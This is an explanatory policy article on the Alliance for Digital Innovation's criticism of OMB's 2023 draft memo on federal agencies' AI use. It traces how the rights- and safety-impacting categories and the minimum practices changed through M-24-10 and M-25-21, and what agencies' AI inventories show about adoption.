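# The Alliance for Digital Innovation's comments on the White House budget office's 2023 draft rules for federal AI use

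## The draft memo, the consultation and the Alliance

On 1 November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management policy to federal agencies, published a draft memo on how agencies may use artificial intelligence. The public had until 5 December to comment. The Alliance for Digital Innovation (the Alliance), a coalition of companies that sell commercial technology to the US government, criticized the draft. Its executive director, Ross Nodurft, took the Alliance's objections to a House subcommittee on 6 December. In *Written Statement of Ross Nodurft* (2023), he warned that the new procedures could slow agencies' adoption of AI and shrink the market of companies offering it. OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, in March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025 under a new president.

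### Why OMB wrote the memo

OMB is best known for the federal budget, but its management side also regularly sends agencies memos on technology and purchasing. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call the AI memos "intermediate instruments", more specific than the principles in an executive order but general enough for agencies with very different jobs. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, so the article is partly an insider's account. Such memos bind agencies, not companies, so any burden the draft placed on vendors would reach them through their government customers. Much of the later argument is about how heavy that burden would be by the time it reached them.

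OMB wrote the draft in response to two laws and an executive order. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, with public input. OMB had not issued a memo by 2022, so Congress more or less repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that told OMB to set minimum risk management practices for government uses that affect people's rights or safety. OMB released the draft two days later. It was more than two years overdue, as the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, complained at the December hearing (House Oversight Committee, *White House Policy on AI*, 2024).

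One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB answered by citing the two statutes and its older authority over federal information technology. Nodurft objected to how the rules would work and did not question this power.

### What the draft contained

The draft memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, carried the name of OMB's director, Shalanda Young. It covered both new and existing AI, whether an agency built it or bought it. The definition of AI did not depend on technical complexity, so a simple statistical model could count as AI, but software that only follows rules written by people did not. The memo did not cover AI inside national security systems.

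Under the draft, each agency would have 60 days from the final memo's issue to name a Chief AI Officer to coordinate its AI use and judge the risks. An existing official with significant AI expertise could take the post. The larger agencies would also need a governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent, and would have a year to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. Every agency that used or expected to use AI covered by the memo would have 180 days to publish a compliance plan.

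The heavier duties applied to two categories of AI:

- Rights-impacting AI produces output that serves as a basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services.
- Safety-impacting AI has the potential to "meaningfully impact" the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

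OMB's draft memo included long lists of AI uses presumed to be safety-impacting, such as controlling an electrical grid, or rights-impacting, such as screening job applicants. The presumption held unless the Chief AI Officer decided otherwise. The Alliance thought the definitions of the two categories were too vague.

For AI in either category, an agency had to carry out these minimum practices:

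- Impact assessment. The agency writes down what the AI is for, what benefit it expects, what could go wrong and whether the underlying data are good enough.
- Real-world testing, in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use.
- Independent evaluation. An office within the agency that had no direct part in developing the system reviews the assessment and the test results. The draft did not call for an outside auditor.
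- Monitoring, with a human review at least once a year and after any significant change. If new risks exceed an acceptable level and the agency cannot practicably reduce them, it stops using the AI.
- Training for the people who operate the system and act on its output.
- Human consideration, so that AI does not intervene directly in high-risk decisions without a person who is accountable.
- Public notice, through a plain-language entry in the agency's inventory of AI uses.

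Rights-impacting AI carried further duties:

- Bias testing. The agency checks whether the system relies on protected characteristics or on proxies for them, and whether it performs worse for some demographic groups. It keeps checking after deployment.
- Consultation with the groups the AI affects, including underserved communities.
- Notice to individuals when AI meaningfully influences a decision about them, such as a denial of benefits.
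- Appeal to a human being who can put a wrong decision right.
- Opt-out in favor of a human alternative, where practicable.

The draft gave agencies until 1 August 2024 to follow the practices. After that date, an agency would have to stop using any noncompliant AI until it complied, even if the system had been running for years.

The draft allowed exceptions to these practices. They did not apply to research and development, or to trying out a product solely to decide whether to buy it. An agency could ask OMB for a time-limited extension. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies were to rely on existing processes wherever possible, such as the Authorization to Operate, an official's formal decision that a system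 may run given its risks. Most of this flexibility lay with each agency's own Chief AI Officer, and Nodurft expected dozens of officers to use it in many different ways.

The draft memo's procurement section made non-binding recommendations, worded with "should" where the minimum practices had "must". Agencies should obtain adequate documentation from vendors, check vendors' performance claims, avoid entrenching incumbents and keep sufficient rights to their data. The minimum practices could still affect vendors, because an agency could hardly assess a commercial product's data or test its performance without some help from the company that made it. OMB also announced that it would develop a separate means of bringing AI contracts into line with the memo, and it asked an interagency council to recommend what documents agencies should require from vendors.

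### The Alliance and its director

The Alliance is a non-profit founded in 2019. Nodurft described its mission as bringing modern commercial technology to government, and listed four areas of advocacy: faster modernization, purchasing rules that favor innovative products, cybersecurity, and the government's technology workforce. He told the subcommittee that its members included leading providers of technology, AI, quantum computing, cybersecurity and professional services. In a March 2023 press release, Easy Dynamics (2023), which had just joined, named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Salesforce, DocuSign, Okta, Splunk, Tenable, Telos and Excella among its fellow members. The membership may have changed by the time of the hearing nine months later.

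These companies make money when agencies buy commercial products, and the Alliance lobbies accordingly. In a letter to President Biden, publicized in the Alliance's *Dozens of Technology Companies Urge the Biden Administration to Open Government*, technology companies asked OMB to make sure agencies obey the existing legal preference for commercial products. The Alliance's forecasts about AI may still be right, and its members know better than most what federal compliance costs, but their financial interest is a reason to seek evidence from other sources. The forecast that vendors would be deterred was also mainly about small and midsized companies, which Amazon and Google are not.

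Nodurft ran OMB's cybersecurity team from June 2015 to December 2017, according to ExecutiveGov's *Former OMB Cyber Chief Ross Nodurft Named Exec Director*, and worked there on agencies' incident response and a risk-based budgeting tool. He later advised companies at the law firm Venable before joining the Alliance in November 2021. His testimony reflects this background and is mostly about process: who makes decisions, what triggers them, what paperwork they require, and whether one agency can reuse another's work. He was still writing about federal buying rules in October 2026, in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology*.

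### Five weeks to comment

In the formal notice, *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), OMB asked the public eight questions, including whether the role of the Chief AI Officer was flexible enough, which presumed uses it should add or remove, whether the minimum practices suited every agency, and what would help agencies write the requirements into contracts. Respondents had a little under five weeks to reply.

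On 27 November, eight days before the deadline, ten organizations asked for at least 60 more days. The text of their letter is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Draft Guidance Extension OMB Final* (2023). The Alliance signed it alongside the Chamber and:

- the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA)
- TechNet
- BSA | The Software Alliance
- the Computer & Communications Industry Association
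- the Security Industry Association
- the National Defense Industrial Association
- the Enterprise Cloud Coalition
- the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies

Their main reason was that OMB was also consulting on changes to FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Much commercial AI reaches agencies as a cloud service, so a vendor would want to read the two proposals together, and the FedRAMP deadline fell on the day of the letter. The signatories also pointed to three pending rules on federal acquisition, two of which already had their comment periods extended to 2 February 2024. They added that the draft's topics were intertwined and that the holidays were coming.

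OMB refused. It gave its ground in a footnote to the response it published with the final memo, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024): the period had been long enough, as the "numerous, varied, and detailed comments" showed, including comments from organizations that had wanted more time. OMB counted 208 submissions. (Text copies of the response show "2082", because a footnote mark runs into the figure.)

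The facts in that footnote are correct. Two of the co-signers filed on the last day, as SIIA's *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023) and TechNet (2023) are both dated 5 December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also filed, but wrote that it could offer only limited feedback. At the hearing, Nodurft welcomed OMB's outreach to industry but also complained that the "short turnaround time" would leave OMB to finish its guidance without the full benefit of what companies knew. OMB's reasoning has a gap, since meeting a deadline does not show that an association's members had time to work through the proposal.

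OMB's refusal to extend the deadline looks defensible, if a little brisk. Neither the ten signatories nor Nodurft named a specific problem that only more time would reveal. A sixty-day extension would have moved the deadline to 3 February 2024, leaving OMB less than eight weeks, instead of sixteen, before the date on which it issued the memo. OMB would have had to read the comments faster or publish later, and Congress had already waited years for the guidance.

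Congress was more receptive to the complaint. The House Oversight Committee's press release on the hearing, *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), cited Nodurft under a heading about the White House making policy with "insufficient industry input". It misnamed his organization the Alliance for American Innovation.

### What is on the record

It is unclear whether the Alliance filed its own letter in the consultation, docket OMB-2023-0020. None has turned up. Nodurft mentions none in his testimony, and the hearing's index of documents includes comments on the draft from the software company Workday but none from the Alliance. The Alliance may still have filed one, because OMB kept a small number of submissions off the public docket and some commenters withdrew theirs. The fullest known statement of the Alliance's views is therefore Nodurft's written testimony, delivered the day after comments closed. The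 joint letter adds only the request for time.

OMB's response to comments is the best guide to why the final memo differs from the draft, but it attributes views to "some commenters" or "many commenters" without identifying them. Where the final memo matches something Nodurft asked for, OMB came to agree with the idea, but the match doesn't prove that the Alliance persuaded it, especially as other trade groups were asking for similar things.

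OMB issued M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. In September it issued M-24-18, a memo on buying AI, and told agencies to update their acquisition policies to fit the new rules (OMB, 2024). On 3 April 2025, President Trump's OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22. M-25-21 merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and put less emphasis on bias and equity. Friedler and Selbst were struck more by what survived, including the Chief AI Officers, the minimum practices and the rule that an agency must follow those practices or stop using the AI.

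## Which uses of AI count as affecting rights or safety

The minimum practices applied only to AI that counted as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, so the memo's burden depended largely on how broadly OMB defined those categories. Nodurft thought the draft left too much to each agency's judgment. Other trade groups complained that it covered far too much, while a civil liberties group feared that agencies would overlook dangerous systems anyway.

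### How the draft sorted AI systems

The practices applied to an AI system if it met one of two definitions or served a purpose on one of two lists. Under the rights definition, the AI's output only had to be "a basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on rights, opportunities or access to services. Young wrote this definition broadly in the draft, so that it covered effects on whole communities as well as individuals and included privacy, credit and healthcare.

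The safety category was looser still, because an AI use qualified if it had the potential to "meaningfully impact" safety, even if the AI's output played no part in a decision. The definition covered well-being as well as life, including mental health and freedom from harassment. It also covered strategic assets, including intellectual property and government information marked sensitive or classified.

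The draft also presumed that AI was safety-impacting if an agency used it to "control or meaningfully influence the outcomes" of any of these activities:

- running dams, emergency services, power grids, fire and food safety systems, elections, traffic control, water systems or nuclear sites
- moving robots in places such as workplaces, schools and hospitals
- applying physical force, or delivering biological agents, chemical agents or damaging electromagnetic pulses
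- moving vehicles
- transporting or developing hazardous chemicals or biological material
- controlling industrial emissions
- handling industrial waste
- designing, building or testing industrial equipment whose failure would endanger people
- responding to insider threats
- controlling access to government buildings or securing them
- enforcing sanctions and trade restrictions

The same test applied to the list of presumed rights-impacting uses:

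- blocking protected speech or limiting its reach
- law enforcement work such as crime forecasting, face matching, cyber intrusions and sentencing
- immigration, asylum and border decisions
- detecting emotions, thoughts or deception
- school admissions, discipline, student aid and monitoring
- tenant screening, home valuation, mortgages and home insurance
- hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and electronic workplace surveillance
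- medical devices, diagnosis, treatment and health insurance
- loans, credit scores, financial audits and penalties
- access to government benefits or services, including biometric log-ins and fraud detection
- child welfare and custody

These lists were not exhaustive, so agencies also had to check every other use of AI against the definitions. The Chief AI Officer could remove a listed use from the category only after determining, through a documented risk assessment of that specific system, that it did not meet the definition. The officer then had 30 days to report the decision to OMB.

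The draft did not define "meaningfully impact" or "meaningfully influence". SIIA also noticed that the rights definition and the rights list used different tests, and asked whether the list was meant to widen or narrow the definition. The draft answered this by allowing a listed use to be removed only if it did not meet the definition. The definition therefore overrode the list, but only if a Chief AI Officer applied it.

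### What the Alliance asked for

Nodurft made four requests about scope in his written testimony. The first was for OMB to name the harms it had in mind. He argued that the draft listed kinds of infrastructure and government activity and left readers "to imagine catastrophic circumstances". He suggested naming loss of life or serious physical harm for safety, and for rights, naming harms that existing law covers, such as discrimination and breaches of consumer protection.

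This criticism applies more to OMB's lists than to its definitions. The safety definition named harms, including death, serious injury, occupational hazards and harassment. Nodurft's examples were narrower than OMB's. They would have made it easier for officials to classify systems if agencies treated them as illustrations, but treating them as limits would have excluded environmental damage, the theft of classified files and power grid failures that injured nobody. SIIA proposed almost the same harms and wanted them treated as limits.

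Nodurft also asked OMB to define "meaningful impact", which he called the trigger for these harms. Strictly, the phrase triggered only the safety category, but the complaint applies equally to "meaningfully influence". At the hearing, he said individual officials would have to approve or reject AI tools using definitions that needed to be more specific. He expected the officials to become too cautious, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Experts warn that OMB's AI guidance could slow federal adoption*.

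The Alliance's most concrete request was that OMB declare in advance that certain uses, "like cybersecurity", affect neither rights nor safety, and exempt those products from the minimum practices. Nodurft argued that this would keep Chief AI Officers at different agencies from reaching different answers.

Lastly, he wanted agencies to put new and generative AI ahead of the machine learning they already used. He observed that AI "has been around in many forms for many years" and that the draft set no order for applying the practices. It is unclear whether he wanted new products to face the practices first or to get through approval first. The draft already directed officials to prioritize generative AI when granting Authorizations to Operate, which would have met part of the second aim.

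Much of the rights list describes older technology, such as credit scoring, face matching and predictions of reoffending, so an agency that started with chatbots would have reached those systems last. There is a reasonable case for leaving older systems until later, because agency staff know how they behave and people may depend on them. But the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties non-profit, wrote that court cases, news coverage and academic research had documented the harms behind the list, and cited its own studies of benefits decisions and school monitoring, among others (CDT 2023).

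### Three test cases

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, gave the Postal Service's software that reads handwritten zip codes as an example of how far the draft might reach. In remarks prepared for the December hearing, he said that if people could opt out of the software, the Postal Service would need thousands of extra employees just to read digits. The zip code is a basis for an action, since it determines where a letter goes, but the effect on any one person's rights is normally slight. Even so, the draft's list included decisions about access to "government benefits or services" and set no threshold of importance, so a cautious official could have treated mail sorting as a listed use.

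The result Ho described was still unlikely. It required the official to treat sorting as a decision about access, the Chief AI Officer to let that stand, and someone to judge a human alternative "practicable". Ho and five co-authors conceded in their comment letter (Stanford RegLab, 2023) that this example was extreme, and they also gave a more realistic one. Internal Revenue Service staff still typed in the digits from paper tax returns, which led to a backlog of 10.2 million returns. Software that read those digits would directly affect people's tax bills, so an agency might well have hesitated to use it.

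The second case comes from OMB's response to comments, which pointed out that assessing a text summarizer is very different when staff use it on news articles than when they use it to review applications for veterans' benefits. Under the draft, summarizing news would normally have fallen outside both categories, while summarizing benefits applications would probably have counted as affecting rights, because a summary that omits a medical record can change the outcome of a claim. Both offices might use the same product, which supports OMB's view that risk depends on use. It also helps explain the vendors' unease, since a company selling a summarizer cannot know which rules its next customer will have to follow.

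The Alliance's complaint is strongest for network-intrusion detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag or block anything that resembles an attack. (The memo did not count detectors that only follow rules written by people as AI.) If a detector missed a data theft, that could affect the safety of sensitive government information, which the draft treated as a strategic asset and almost every agency holds. Read literally, the draft could count a routine security product as safety-impacting because of what it protected.

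Nodurft asked OMB to exempt cybersecurity "products and services", a much broader remedy than this problem required. Many security products monitor people as well as machines. An insider-threat tool, for example, may compare an employee's log-ins, downloads and messages with their usual behavior, and the employee could lose their access or their job over a false alarm. Face recognition at a log-in page is also a security measure, and it can lock someone out of their benefits. The draft had put responses to insider threats on the safety list, and workplace surveillance and biometric log-ins on the rights list, but Nodurft's request made no exception for any of these.

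Neither Nodurft nor OMB proposed a narrower exemption, which would have been easier to defend. OMB could have exempted tools that inspect software and network traffic, as long as their output led to no action against an individual and could not shut down a critical system. That would have covered most malware scanners.

### Too broad, or too easy to miss

Other trade groups objected more strongly to the draft's breadth. The Information Technology Industry Council wrote that OMB was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk", as Nextgov/FCW reported, and SIIA's letter contains nearly the same sentence. SIIA and Nodurft also give the same two examples of existing law, discrimination and consumer protection. The groups may have shared drafts, so their agreement counts for less than independent readings would. "Virtually all" is also an exaggeration, as the news summarizer shows.

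The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said, more mildly, that the rights definition "could capture non-high risk AI", and warned that this would divert resources from the systems that needed them. BSA | The Software Alliance made a complaint close to Nodurft's. According to Nextgov/FCW, it objected that the threshold at which the practices began to apply was unclear.

Ho's group is the best check on the industry's argument. Its members included Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, and a former Social Security official with three decades at the agency. Stanford RegLab helps agencies build AI, so Ho has some stake in keeping procedures light, but the group also warned that government relied too much on vendors. It still found that the rights definition could "swallow up most applications of AI". It argued that, read literally, the definition might cover campsite permits, the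 price of mailing a package and 600,000 patent applications a year.

The Alliance also distinguished between AI that decides a case and AI that assists the person deciding it. Social Security could use AI to digitize documents, search or summarize a file, choose the order in which judges hear cases, or look for errors in a draft ruling, while a person still decides every appeal. The Alliance thought it made little sense to treat all of these uses as equally rights-impacting. Some of them do matter to claimants, since software that sets the order of cases also determines who waits longest.

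Ho's group doubted that Chief AI Officers would use their power to remove harmless systems from the category, because an official can get into trouble for granting an exception but rarely for imposing a needless procedure. In its letter, the group cited modern GPS satellites, which ended up with outdated software because someone mistook an offhand example in policy guidance for a requirement.

CDT worried about the opposite error, writing that "people fail to recognize high-risk AI uses". It cited a study in which graduate-level computer scientists misjudged who an AI system might harm and how, and a finding by NASA's inspector general that staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. CDT wanted OMB to keep everything on the lists, add several uses, give worked examples and regularly check whether agencies were classifying their systems correctly.

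CDT and the Alliance therefore agreed that agencies needed more detailed guidance, though they hoped it would move the boundary in opposite directions. Wrongly including a harmless tool is easier to correct than wrongly leaving out a harmful one, because the agency's staff and vendor will notice the paperwork and complain. When a harmful tool is left out, there may be no assessment or notice, and nobody outside the agency may know. That is a good argument for long lists if harmless systems are easy to remove from them, but the draft did not make removal especially easy.

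### What OMB changed

OMB revised both the definitions and the lists after complaints that they covered innocuous uses. It also moved the lists to an appendix, where it could update them more easily. Some commenters wanted a single exhaustive list of consequential decisions, but OMB rejected this, saying that AI was changing too fast and the government's work was too varied for any list to be complete. It also rejected other commenters' request for tiers of high, limited and low risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, preferring what it called a "more streamlined approach" with one threshold for high risk.

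OMB argued against the exhaustive list on the grounds that risk depends heavily on context. That is also a reason against a blanket exemption for cybersecurity, since a whole class of products is unlikely to be harmless in every agency. But OMB could still have presumed that malware scanners were low-risk unless an officer found otherwise, just as it presumed that some other uses were high-risk. Vendors would have gained some certainty, and agencies could still have identified exceptions.

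The wording changed as follows between the draft, M-24-10 and the memo that replaced it in 2025:

| | Draft (November 2023) | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in a decision about rights | "a basis" | "a principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| Whose rights | An individual's or a community's | A specific individual's or entity's | An individual's or entity's |
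| Test for safety | Potential to "meaningfully impact" safety | Output produces an action, or is "a principal basis" for a decision, that could "significantly impact" safety | "A principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect |
| Test for listed uses | "Control or meaningfully influence" | "Control or significantly influence" | "A principal basis" |
| Listed uses | 11 safety, 11 rights | 14 safety, 14 rights | 15 in one list |
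| Cybersecurity | No exception | Exception from the opt-out duty only | No general exemption; no opt-out duty |

The important change in M-24-10 was the addition of the word "principal". Young told agencies to consider whether the particular output served as a principal basis for a decision or action, which excludes much background assistance. Ho's group had asked for almost the same wording, proposing "the principal basis" and "substantially influence". OMB's "a principal basis" is slightly broader, since a decision can have more than one. The group had also wanted to limit the entry on public services to "significant" ones, and OMB limited it to "critical" ones.

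Nodurft's own requests were less successful. OMB replaced "meaningfully" with "significantly" but didn't define that word either. It dropped intellectual property from the safety definition but kept mental health, the environment and critical infrastructure. It gave new and existing AI the same deadline. OMB also added uses to the lists, including gunshot detection, imitating someone's voice without consent, and monitoring tenants in public housing, which CDT had asked for.

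Security tools benefited slightly from changes beyond the opt-out exception. OMB removed responses to insider threats from the safety list, and its tighter definition helped them as it did other uses of AI. The exception only freed agencies from offering an opt-out from AI used "solely" to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. The opt-out duty applied only to rights-impacting AI, so OMB evidently expected some security tools to fall into that category, where the other practices still applied. Workplace surveillance also stayed on the rights list.

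Under M-24-10, the zip-code reader easily falls outside the rights category because sorting one letter has no significant effect on anyone's access to a critical service. The "principal basis" test does not exclude it, since the software's reading is the main basis for where the letter goes.

Whether the veterans' summarizer counts as affecting rights or safety now depends on how claims examiners use it. The summary is probably a principal basis for the decision if the examiner reads nothing else, but probably not if the examiner reads the whole file and uses the summary to find things. An agency could easily write in its paperwork that examiners read the whole file while busy staff read only the summary.

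Whether an intrusion detector counts as safety-impacting remains uncertain. A detector that only alerts an analyst, who then investigates, has a good chance of falling outside the definition. But if it automatically blocks traffic, it "produces an action", and it could still be safety-impacting if it protects classified files or a critical system.

### A single category in 2025

M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced the two categories with "high-impact AI". The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

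- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The environment is no longer on the list. The definition's "principal basis" test now also applies to the presumed uses, which removes the mismatch SIIA found in 2023. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed area without being high-impact, if its output is not in fact a principal basis for the decision. That answers much of Ho's concern about document readers and search tools. But OMB also stated that AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the practices just by having someone sign off.

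Removing a listed use also became easier. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could remove one, based on a risk assessment, and could not delegate the decision. Under M-25-21, another appropriate official can decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing.

Cybersecurity still has no general exemption. M-25-21 dropped the opt-out duty, so the exception in M-24-10 is no longer needed. Workplace surveillance is also no longer on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but recommending disciplinary action against a federal employee still is. An agency can therefore run an insider-threat tool without that presumption until the tool's output helps determine whom the agency disciplines. An automatic intrusion blocker on a critical system may still qualify as high-impact, and the agency has to decide by applying the definition, much as it did in 2024.

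## Whether the required practices would slow adoption and deter vendors

Nodurft predicted that the minimum practices would slow agencies down and drive vendors away, especially small ones. Agencies have reported many more uses of AI every year since, so the rules did not stop adoption. But OMB replaced the practices before they applied in full to most of the systems they covered, and there is hardly any evidence of their effect on small vendors.

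### The Alliance's argument

Nodurft put his case about vendors into a few sentences of written testimony. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Each agency's Chief AI Officer controls how the agency judges an AI tool's risk, and whether staff may use it.
2. Without more guidance from OMB, the officers will set up different procedures.
3. Each difference costs a vendor about the same amount of work, however much it sells.
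4. Small and midsized companies can least afford this work, so they are the first to stop selling to the government.
5. Agencies lose access to new technology.

Nodurft never stated step 3, but his argument depends on it. Without it, uneven procedures would not hurt small companies more than large ones. He also gave no figures for the cost of compliance. Kate Goodloe of BSA, another witness at the hearing, also called for a harmonized policy across agencies, according to TechTarget's *Federal procurement of AI tools hurt by White House rules*.

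To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose preparing the documents for one agency's review takes $60,000 of staff time. A small company sells $200,000 of software to each of five agencies, and a large company sells $5 million to each. If all five agencies accept the same documents, the small company spends 6% of its federal revenue on them and the large one 0.24%. If each agency requires entirely different documents, the small company spends 30%, which may well be more than its profit, and the large one 1.2%. If each agency after the first requires $12,000 of changes, the small company spends about 11%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much the agencies' procedures differ.

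Nodurft also warned at the hearing that vague definitions would make officials too cautious. That warning does not depend on these costs, because officials could become cautious even if every agency used identical forms. Their caution would hurt a large vendor as much as a start-up.

### How much the draft left to each agency

Nodurft had good reason to expect procedures to differ between agencies. In the draft, Young encouraged agencies to add their own presumed uses to OMB's lists and to develop practices beyond the minimum. The Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or another office that already did testing could carry out the independent evaluation. Agencies buying the same product could easily have reviewed it differently.

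Every agency had to follow the same minimum practices. An officer could waive one but had to explain the decision to OMB within 30 days. Only OMB could give an agency more time to comply, and the agency had to show why it could not meet the deadline, how it was reducing the risk in the meantime and how it would eventually comply.

Waivers would have made the burden lighter but less predictable, because a vendor whose product had a waiver at one agency might still have faced the full set of practices at another.

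The exclusion for trying out a product before buying it was probably more useful to a small company. A start-up could show that its product worked before anyone needed an impact assessment, as long as the agency was not yet using the product in its operations. The start-up would still have to help with the paperwork before the agency put the product to real use, but by then it would have a likely customer. This weakens step 4 of the argument, since the company would not have to spend the money just to get noticed. The similar exclusion for research ended once the AI helped make recommendations or decisions about real people.

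Nodurft also worried that agencies would add the new rules to their existing technology and security procedures without working out how they fitted together. The draft partly addressed this by telling agencies to rely on the Authorization to Operate and other existing processes. That could spare a vendor a second approval process, but it would not have produced a common procedure, because each agency issues its own authorizations. In Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter reports complaints that the authorization process assesses security at a single point in time and that agencies usually have to reassess a system after major changes. This is awkward for AI products, which can change quickly.

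### The remedies and OMB's replies

To reduce repeated work, Nodurft wanted OMB to create a repository where agencies could reuse "various product or testing documents". He did not say who would run it, or whether an agency would have to accept the documents it found there. The idea works better for facts about the product, such as its known limitations and standard test results, than for the impact assessment, which depends on what the agency does with the product. In the invented example, a repository would lower the small company's costs from 30% of revenue toward 6%, though probably not all the way.

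According to OMB's response, "many commenters" wanted something similar, including a single form that any agency would accept. OMB agreed in the final memo to use a council of Chief AI Officers to share templates, examples of key documents, lessons learned and technical information on testing. Sharing these would make agencies' forms more alike, but OMB did not promise that one agency would accept another's results, which would have saved vendors the most work.

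Other commenters thought the officers had too much freedom to grant waivers. OMB kept the waivers but told officers to certify annually that each waiver was still valid and to publish a summary of it with its justification. This was meant to help the public monitor agencies, but vendors could also use the summaries to see where officers disagreed.

Nodurft also asked for more time before agencies had to publish their compliance plans, but OMB kept that deadline at 180 days after the memo. OMB probably had little room to change it, since the draft tied the plans and their timing to the AI in Government Act. OMB did move the deadline for following the minimum practices from 1 August to 1 December 2024, after many commenters called the first date too aggressive and pointed out that OMB's own action on buying AI was not due until September.

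Some commenters wanted a central authority to check compliance through FedRAMP or a similar security process, an idea Nodurft's testimony did not mention. OMB refused, saying that FedRAMP validates broadly applicable security controls, while the minimum practices mostly concern how a particular agency uses AI. This is a good reason not to certify impact assessments centrally, but a weaker reason not to check a product's general documentation once for all agencies, since that documentation is the same for every buyer.

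Adding more checks to FedRAMP, as vendors wanted, might have worked against them. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that multiple agencies blamed FedRAMP delays for holding up their use of AI. More checks could have lengthened those delays, and a small company can rarely afford to wait long for its first sale.

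### What happened to adoption

Civilian agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. FedScoop reported 710 entries for 2023 and a first count of 1,757 for 2024. Late submissions raised the 2024 total to 2,133 in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 for 2025.

| Inventory | AI uses reported | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting or high-impact uses |
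|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | Not reported |
| 2024, first count (December 2024) | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, revised count (January 2025) | 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 |

Government Executive reported 105% growth in 2025, but it compared the new total with the first count for 2024. Compared with the revised count, the growth was 69%.

Some of that growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to more complete reporting that included research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the government's total would have grown by about half.

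Another reporting rule kept the total down. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report 20 common uses just once each, however many offices relied on them. These included drafting documents, summarizing reports, writing code and managing cybersecurity controls. According to FedScoop, OMB official Eric Ueland said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. A single rollout on that scale may change more work than dozens of small pilots. Many of the individual entries are small or unfinished, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known status were still in a pilot or an earlier stage.

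The inventories are good evidence that the memo did not make AI too troublesome for agencies to adopt, but they cannot show how fast adoption would have been without the memo. Generative AI was spreading through offices everywhere in these years, and agencies would have wanted it under almost any rules. The practices could therefore have slowed adoption somewhat even though the totals rose sharply.

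The timing makes the memo's effect even harder to judge. Agencies did not have to follow the practices until 1 December 2024, so most of that year's growth came earlier. OMB then extended the deadline by up to a year for 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the first count, according to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). OMB replaced the memo four months after the original deadline, when many of those extensions could still have been in effect.

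The extensions support the Alliance's view that agencies needed more time, even after OMB had added four months. But Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, wrote that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the riskier uses and independent evaluations for more than 70% (Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*). If both sets of figures describe the same 227 uses, at least 160 of them had both an extension and a finished impact assessment. Many agencies may have been missing only one or two of the practices.

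OMB also considered whether refusing an extension would interrupt critical government services. In practice, then, it was less ready to switch systems off than the memo's wording might suggest. Martorana wrote that OMB had granted extensions in "select cases", but it had granted nine in ten of those requested. Neither she nor the council gave a total for waivers.

### Caution, inconsistency and small vendors

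Agencies were much better at producing plans than they had been under earlier AI policies. Wang and colleagues found that by October 2024, 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 executive order required. But the study measured whether agencies had completed formal steps, and did not show whether those steps improved anything.

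The study also found reasons to expect slow reviews. Among publicly named Chief AI Officers, 89% also held another post. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that requested money for these officers' work asked for an average of just $270,000. Two thirds of the agencies with compliance plans reported barriers to using AI responsibly, commonly a shortage of money, skilled staff, computing infrastructure or good data. Some also complained of unclear rules, and the Treasury said that definitions of AI kept changing. After interviewing several officers, the researchers warned of "compliance theater", in which following the rules matters more than leading the agency's work on AI. One of the researchers, Daniel Ho, had criticized the draft in 2023, so he already had a view on the subject.

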